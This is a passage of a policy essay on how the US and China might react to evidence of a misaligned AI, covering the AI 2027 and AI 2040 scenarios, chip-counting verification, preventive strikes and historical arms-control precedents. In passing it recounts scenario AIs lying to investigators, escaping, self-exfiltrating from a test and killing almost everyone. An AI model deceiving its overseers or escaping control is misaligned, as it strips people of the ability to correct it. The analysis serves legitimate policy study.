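
Delaney's third premise is that the United States would give way. His main reason is that most Americans care little about achieving world dominance and a great deal about avoiding nuclear war. China would probably agree to limit its own AI too, since a country frightened enough to attack would want a general slowdown. If China kept racing while sabotaging American datacentres, the United States would be much more likely to hit back.

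Evidence of misalignment could help keep the peace here. Delaney observes that an American government might explain a slowdown as a response to its own safety worries. A president who can point to a published memo about a misaligned system can say that he is stopping the system to protect Americans, when the decision would otherwise look like surrender.

An attack could remove this explanation. If Chinese malware had damaged a datacentre, anyone who proposed a pause for safety would seem to be proposing what Beijing wanted. Seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 simulated a Chinese campaign against the US, using the RAND platform that Smith and colleagues used for Robot Insurgency. In the games, China exploited Americans' real grievances about AI safety and lost jobs, then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to separate protest from foreign influence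 and sabotage quickly enough to respond. A government in that position might treat honest safety campaigners as part of the attack.

### Why a deal may fail even if both sides want one

Fighting over a dangerous AI project would cost both countries a great deal, so there should usually be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asked why governments sometimes fight anyway in a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*. One of his answers is that each side has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. Another is that a side expecting to become stronger can't convincingly promise to keep the deal once it has.

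The American government knows better than China how well it has contained the suspect system. It will probably say that the system is under control whether or not it is, to avoid an attack or a demand for concessions. China knows how close it is to attacking, but would exaggerate this to make the United States stop. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so American officials could mistake a serious threat for a bluff.

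Trusting a promise is a harder problem. Suppose the two countries are dividing influence worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it and loses 20 from the war, so each expects 30. The United States promises that if China keeps the peace, it will give China half, worth 50, after building superintelligence. Both would prefer this to war. But by then the United States could take everything, so China should accept only if it is at least 60% sure that the United States will keep its word.

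Suppose there is also a 36% chance that the American system is misaligned and will destroy what both sides value, and that an attack would prevent this. The offer is then worth only 0.64 × 50 = 32 to China, even if the United States is completely honest. China would need to be about 94% sure of American honesty to accept. If the chance of misalignment exceeded 40%, no promise to share the gains would be enough. The United States would also have to offer to stop and repair the system, and China would need a way to check that it had.

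Delaney considers having the United States bind itself by writing into its AI's rules that the AI must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. A warning shot would undermine this promise, because a misaligned AI doesn't reliably follow its rules.

He also questions whether the United States would want to crush China even if it could. A government with overwhelming power might prefer trade and rapid growth to a damaging confrontation, especially if a few Chinese warheads survived. That makes the promise somewhat easier to believe, but Chinese leaders would have to stake their survival on a guess about what future American presidents will find worthwhile.

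### Sabotage and plans for war in *AI 2027*

The leading country may have its own reason to attack after a warning shot. If OpenBrain shelves Agent-4 while DeepCent keeps going, the United States could protect its lead by holding DeepCent back. The committee members who oppose a slowdown consider this too extreme, but American officials draw up contingency plans for strikes on Chinese datacentres.

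They never use them in either ending, but they do use cyberattacks. Early in 2027, after China steals an OpenBrain model, the President orders an attack on DeepCent. China has already isolated much of its computing power from the internet, and the attack does little serious damage. Later attacks and China's precautions against them slow DeepCent by 25% at first and by 40% by February 2028.

Even the larger slowdown, 40%, falls well short of stopping the project. At that rate, DeepCent loses 0.4 months of progress each month, so it would need 15 months to lose the half year that Delaney uses as his test. At 25%, it would need two years. The two countries' AIs reach their bargain in July 2028, only five months after the slowdown reaches 40%.

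China's leaders consider war mainly because they fear permanent American dominance. The news about Agent-4 instead makes them worry about their own model. But the American response to the warning shot adds to their fear of dominance, because Washington makes up for the slowdown by concentrating computing power in OpenBrain. In the AI Futures Project's companion story, Agent-4's escape does more to bring the countries close to war.

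### Games about preventive attack

RAND designed a game called Breakwater to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND published its overview, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, in April 2026, after early plays of the game, and describes what it learned as initial observations and hypotheses. These are a starting point for further games, but are too preliminary to show how governments would behave.

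The game's stated questions don't include misalignment, but a warning shot would be relevant to the one about beliefs. If it convinced players that AGI was close, they might become more willing to attack, whereas a sign that the leading project had stalled could persuade them to wait. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, found something similar in another RAND exercise. Participants who thought that getting AGI first would bring an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

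### The Chinese nuclear programme, 1963–64

The American government once seriously considered attacking a rival's project to stop a dangerous technology. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the debate over China's first atomic bomb. According to one adviser, President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. Another official recalled him wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities. The documents show that officials began contingency planning for air attacks, although Kennedy's national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed conversations about an attack as just talk.

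In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, sent the Pentagon's civilian leaders a list of ways to force China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. The list included sabotage, a naval blockade, an invasion by Chinese Nationalists, conventional bombing and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called overt military force unrealistic. He warned that China might retaliate, and that even if it signed under pressure, it might not comply.

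LeMay thought Soviet support could determine whether the result was escalation or a quick Chinese surrender. In May, Bundy proposed private talks on the problem to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who wasn't interested. That summer, Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to raise it with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who also refused to cooperate. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a joint military strike in mind.

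The Americans then considered acting without Moscow. The National Security Archive (2001) notes that they discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan. After one meeting in 1963, the CIA and the Pentagon began to favour covert operations, including a possible raid by Taiwanese commandos.

American intelligence was a poor guide to what a raid should hit. Analysts expected China to build a plutonium bomb and mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. They also thought a plant at Lanzhou was too small to enrich uranium for weapons, when it was only months away from producing enough for a bomb. A raid meant to cut off China's plutonium could have left Lanzhou untouched. A government could make a similar mistake by bombing an AI project's largest datacentre while the suspect system ran somewhere else.

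By late 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, had concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't greatly threaten American interests and that the United States would suffer heavy political damage if it attacked alone. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study from that October described the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attacks on its territory. Bundy was still attracted to using force, but Lyndon Johnson, who had become president in November, faced an election in 1964 and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its bomb without interference on 16 October 1964. Officials discussed force for some months afterwards, but those at the top no longer considered it an option unless China first attacked a neighbour.

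Burr and Richelson conclude that the President had tacitly decided to live with the Chinese bomb. He could do so partly because China's leaders controlled it and had reason to fear American retaliation. A government that believed a rival had lost control of its AI could not rely on either restraint. But the government would face the same practical doubts about its intelligence reports, its partners and the other side's response. Those doubts helped prevent an attack on China even when Kennedy regarded a Chinese bomb as intolerable.

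## Turning an alarm into a joint slowdown

When Averell Harriman sounded out Khrushchev about the Chinese bomb in the summer of 1963, his main business in Moscow was a treaty to limit American, Soviet and British nuclear tests. He got the treaty, nine years after an American test went badly wrong and set off a worldwide campaign for one. So rivals can agree on limits after an alarm, but several things have to go right in between:

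1. Both governments accept that the danger applies to their own systems as well as the other side's.
2. Their officials can reach each other quickly and know whom to call.
3. Each side expects to do better under the terms than by racing, whether it is ahead or behind.
4. Each can check what the other is doing.
5. Leaders on both sides can defend the deal at home.

Governments that believe in the danger and like the terms of a joint slowdown are in an assurance game, in which each will hold back if it expects the other to do the same. Regular contact and inspections give them grounds for that expectation. A warning shot can frighten leaders and voters within a week, but nobody can build an inspection system that fast. A shared limit is therefore much more likely if someone has developed an inspection system beforehand.

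### Why the treaty offers fail in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, China first approaches the United States about arms control in August 2027, before OpenBrain has any evidence against Agent-4. The two countries reach no agreement. American diplomats have already considered whether both sides could halt research if someone found an AI going rogue, since large datacentres are hard to miss and nuclear treaties offer a place to start. But officials think a rogue AI is unlikely, and they prefer measures that increase America's lead. China also has only a seventh as much AI computing power as American companies, so an official in Washington could easily see the offer as the losing side asking for a truce.

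In the race ending, China tries again in November. Its leader is frightened of misalignment and offers large concessions, while the Americans believe that retraining has fixed Agent-4. The values from the earlier worked example show how much that belief matters. Finishing first with a safe system is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0.3 and a loss of control 0. Suppose the side that is ahead has an 80% chance of winning. If the systems are certainly safe, racing is worth 0.86 to that side and 0.44 to its rival. The total is 1.3, the most a deal could give them to divide, so they gain nothing jointly from a deal.

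If both sides put the chance of misalignment at 36%, racing is worth 0.55 to the leader and 0.28 to the other side, so both do better with an even split, worth 0.65 each. The leader prefers an even split once it puts the chance above about 24%. If the two sides were level, an even split would be better than racing at any chance of misalignment above zero.

In November the two sides disagree about the danger. If China believes the 36% figure and America believes the systems are safe, both would still gain from a deal that gave America between about 66% and 78% of the total. China's concessions may have amounted to roughly such a deal. But the United States would have to stop immediately and collect its share later, when China might have caught up and changed its mind. If nothing is wrong with Agent-4, it is reasonable to ask "Why stop when we are winning?", and continuing also means the President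 doesn't have to rely on a Chinese promise.

The talks get further in the slowdown ending. In December 2027, diplomats consider pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research into one international project, and creating an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both countries have already been working on technology to enforce such agreements. *AI 2027* describes the main problem as political, because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would catch cheating, whatever its engineers think.

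The timing is also bad. The two companies' systems are about equally capable that month, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power, so China would benefit from a freeze and the United States from waiting. The United States later requires location tracking and other tamper-resistant controls in all chips, which would have been useful for a treaty, but it does so alone and while tightening its export controls.

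When the governments do sign a treaty, in July 2028, each side gradually replaces its chips with new ones that can run only AIs bound by the treaty. Both follow the same timetable, so neither can gain by dropping out halfway. They don't need to find every old chip, because a country that broke the treaty would first have to defeat the new AIs running on most of its chips. But inspectors can confirm which system a chip is running without knowing what that system is trying to do. In the scenario's race ending, a similar replacement takes place under international monitoring, and the jointly designed AI kills almost everyone.

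### A slowdown by design

In July 2026 the same team, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which a deal works. Subtitled *Plan A*, it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. The American and Chinese governments in the scenario hold back superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Thomas Larsen told Axios that the team wanted the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

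The deal follows several incidents rather than a single warning shot. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that these "Mythos moments", named after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, convince Washington that it is losing control of events. Analysts still insist that China would overtake a country that slowed down alone, so the president proposes a joint regime. According to SmarterX, a marketing blog, Congress passes a transparency law in 2027 that changes little, AI becomes the biggest issue in the 2028 election, and the candidates back competing plans, including one to fight China with an American-led coalition.

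The alarms could therefore be mostly about how capable AI has become. Such evidence could just as easily push a country to race, but the story rules this out by assumption. Alexander says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while China and everyone else behave as they plausibly would. *AI 2040* is a fair test of whether China might accept a good offer and whether the two sides could enforce the deal. It can't show that a frightened American government would make the offer.

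China accepts partly because it shares the American worries and partly because it is behind, so an enforced tie improves its position. The United States gives up its lead in exchange for time and safety, which a government values highly only if it already believes in the danger.

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that China would see itself as losing. It estimates the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and lists many technologies in which China leads, from batteries to industrial robots. A rising power that doesn't expect to lose might not want one of the most invasive agreements in history. A member of the scenario's team replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is right, and it fits the calculation above, in which evenly matched rivals agree on terms most easily, but it doesn't help if each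 government is confident that it will win.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said that the United States should now regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If he is right, the United States would lose much less ground by pausing first than it does in models where the rival keeps its full speed. The team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at 5–20%. Even if it happened, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

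### Counting the chips

Plan A assumes that each side will cheat if it can. As Alexander describes it, the two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, locate all existing ones, and move them into licensed datacentres that each side's auditors can inspect. Only a few companies design such chips, and a few factories make them. Most existing chips sit in datacentres that use as much electricity as a city, and sales records should reveal many of the rest. The team estimates that governments could find 98.5% of them.

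The monitoring equipment isn't finished yet, and Alexander thinks it would take one or two years to get ready. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first set would cost less than ten billion dollars, and the equipment would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new datacentre. Money therefore isn't much of an obstacle, but the delay is a serious one, because in *AI 2027* only about three months pass between the memo about Agent-4 and the last plausible chance of human control.

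A country could still hide the remaining 1.5%. If a dangerous training run needed all of a country's chips for one month, it would take about five and a half years on 1.5% of them, or a little over two if better methods halved the necessary computing every year. The team expects a hidden project to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is a harder goal than finishing one run. But counting chips works less well as research improves, and Alexander warns that once someone can train a dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, a deal between countries that don't trust each other becomes impossible.

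Kokotajlo also wants companies to publish everything about how they train their models. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous method, and governments could see which values a company had built into its AI. But a hidden project could read the same publications. *AI 2040*, as quoted in the critical review, concedes that a breakthrough made in public "would be a huge gift" to any covert project.

The plan also has to deal with what happens if the agreement breaks down. Computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so when the race resumes, each side may have ten or a hundred times as much as before. The slowdown would then have made the race faster. Kokotajlo proposes that the countries destroy the datacentres built since the deal. In practice, each side would be able to destroy the other's computers, knowing that the other would do the same in return.

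This fear of collapse explains why Plan A doesn't stop AI development outright. Alexander notes that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He wants to benefit from an agreement while it holds. Under the plan, the US and China would raise the permitted level of AI together, pause in the mid-2030s at systems about as good as the best human experts, and use those systems for alignment work. *Executive summary*, a reader's outline, quotes the team as saying that the choice between this and a complete stop might depend partly on how optimistic one is about the future of a US–China deal.

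### Who decides what is too dangerous?

*AI 2040* gives an example of what could happen if the monitoring works and an American auditor finds something worrying in a Chinese laboratory. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results with AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this because they test models before release, and the test means little if a model can then learn something new. Chinese regulators think it's fine. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

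The critical review objects that this is what countries do without an agreement. It argues that a treaty should narrow the dispute, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are supposed to do, and that governments will hesitate to let a rival threaten their economies without knowing how disagreements would be settled. The team member replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better proposal, and still thought the arrangement better than the present situation. It probably is, since two leaders arguing about a known result are less likely to make a terrible mistake than two leaders guessing. But the objection is right that there is a gap, because it's hard to see who would settle a disagreement between them.

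The same critic raises a possibly more serious problem with warning signs. Nuclear deterrence relies on radar, which can detect a launch and, as the Norwegian rocket showed in 1995, clear up a false alarm within minutes. The sign that an AI project had become dangerous would be a panel of experts agreeing that it probably had, and AI experts notoriously disagree. A government could therefore trigger the destruction of everyone's datacentres for some unrelated advantage and claim to be acting on a warning.

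An agreement could reduce this problem by specifying in advance what evidence would trigger a slowdown. For example, the two countries might agree that if a model copies itself out of a sealed test run on computers supplied by both, they will stop training every model above a certain size until engineers from both countries have repeated the test. They would still argue about borderline cases, but it would be harder for either to claim that a clear case was borderline.

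Leaders would also have to persuade their own voters to accept the inspections. Under the plan, governments could tap most of the traffic between people and AIs. According to the critical review, the plan allows at most 100,000 high-end chips for consumer services that keep no record of what users ask, and up to 100 billion for uses without that privacy, a ratio of about one to a million. The team member replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that the alternatives would lead to worse surveillance. That reply might persuade someone who expects superintelligence soon, but voters who don't will compare the plan with the privacy they have today.

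A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that a leader has to connect them before a deal makes sense. The reader also thought that a government alarmed enough to sign a deal would probably take over the AI companies first.

### How long earlier alarms took

Nuclear testing and the Cuban missile crisis give some idea of how long governments take to act on an alarm. Biologists in the 1970s moved faster, but they were making rules for themselves.

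| Alarm | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo test, 1 March 1954 | Both sides stop testing, November 1958 | 4 years 8 months |
| Castle Bravo test, 1 March 1954 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 9 years 5 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Hotline agreement, 20 June 1963 | 8 months |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963 | 9 months |
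| Worrying results in gene splicing, June 1973 | Scientists call for a moratorium, July 1974 | 13 months |

Castle Bravo was an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misunderstood how one of the ingredients would react. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. Within five weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

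The warning from Castle Bravo's fallout was public, physical and impossible to blame on the other side, yet the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing for more than four years. By the time they stopped, each had just finished a large series of tests and had less to lose by stopping. Eisenhower's science advisers had told him that a halt would leave the United States ahead for some years. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 monitoring stations could detect most explosions. The fallout helped create public pressure for a halt, but the advisers and the Geneva experts made a halt look safe to American officials.

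The moratorium was not backed by a treaty. New data soon suggested that underground tests were harder to detect than the Geneva experts had thought, and the two sides could not agree on inspections. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and in May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which led to the collapse of a summit. The Soviet Union prepared a new series of tests during the Berlin crisis and began them on 1 September 1961. The United States resumed two weeks later. More nuclear explosions took place in 1962 than in any other year. Kokotajlo wants to prevent this kind of rebound by destroying new datacentres.

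The 1963 test ban treaty succeeded because it left out underground tests, which the two sides could not agree how to inspect. The Americans had wanted seven visits a year and the Soviets had offered three. Harriman and his counterparts banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each country could detect from outside the other's territory. To win over his generals, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Fallout declined sharply, but the arms race continued, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. An AI agreement built on the same principle would limit only what the two sides could already see, such as the size of training runs in large datacentres.

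The Cuban missile crisis probably did more than Castle Bravo to bring about the test ban treaty. It frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev personally and made both more willing to reach an agreement. Both also had other motives, including Kennedy's hope of putting pressure on China. Castle Bravo was the reason they chose nuclear testing as the subject.

The crisis also exposed a simpler problem, slow communication between the leaders. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and he resorted to broadcasting his replies on the radio. American diplomats had proposed a direct link months before the crisis, and the alarm got both governments to accept it. The agreement of June 1963 specified the cable route and the equipment, and it required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The hotline, a pair of teleprinter terminals, opened on 30 August.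 It didn't limit any weapons, and the Soviet arsenal grew for another two decades.

Kokotajlo sees an important difference between these cases and AI. He said in the interview that a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, but he thinks its AIs more likely than not would under current conditions. A government that agreed with him would want restraint for its own protection, even without a treaty, but it would first have to accept the warning.

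### A pause by biologists

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from different organisms. Nobody had fallen ill, but they worried that the experiments could make bacteria resistant to antibiotics or give them genes from viruses that cause tumours. The moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The American government issued guidelines in 1976.

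As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, most depended on public grants, and a seven-month delay meant little more than publishing late. The scientists who raised the alarm could also carry out the remedy themselves, so they didn't need to persuade a general or a president. Like the company pauses of 2026, theirs ended when the people who had called it were satisfied.

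Soviet biologists attended the Asilomar meeting. By then, their government had set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that went on to use genetic engineering to develop weapons, including antibiotic-resistant germs. The moratorium did not bind Biopreparat, and in practice neither did the treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month after the meeting and had no inspectors. The secret programme shows that scientists can believe their whole profession is exercising restraint while another state does the opposite. It doesn't show that the scientists failed in their own aim, which was to prevent accidents in open laboratories.

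### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

It took eight months after a crisis to agree on the hotline, but the United States and China have started before one. After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had announced on 25 September a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement the following day referred to the dialogue as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

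The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the fullest official description on 10 November. He expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, alongside a summit on 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue.

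As of 17 November, the U.S.-China AI talks had not yet taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Whether they took place that month is unconfirmed. Bessent had said that either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but public statements didn't cover who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

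They also do not make clear what counts as serious. The July attack on Hugging Face would seem to qualify, though a government could argue that an incident with no Chinese victims was a domestic matter. The memo about Agent-4 would be a harder case. It reported a suspicion about a secret system that had harmed nobody, and an alert would have revealed to China that the system existed and that OpenBrain might have to switch it off.

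Sending an alert also doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. A government could warn the other side and let its company resume training an hour later without breaking any promise Bessent described. The nuclear notification convention signed after Chernobyl likewise obliges a country to report a release of radiation but not to close its reactors. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

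The channel could still make a slowdown easier. A warning about one's own system is embarrassing, so the recipient has more reason to believe it than an accusation against the recipient's system. If the United States had used such a channel to tell China how Agent-4 lied to its investigators, Chinese engineers could have looked for the same fault in DeepCent-1 months earlier. But they might also have concluded that OpenBrain was in trouble and this was the time to overtake it.

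Much depends on whether officials in the two countries already know each other. Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials on each side in regular contact, as in the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, when the two governments' staffs talked constantly even though the Soviet Union was spying on the Manhattan Project. These officials could agree in advance what each country would do in the first days after an alert, such as keeping the suspect model switched off while both run the same test on their own systems. Bessent mentioned no such arrangement in his remarks.
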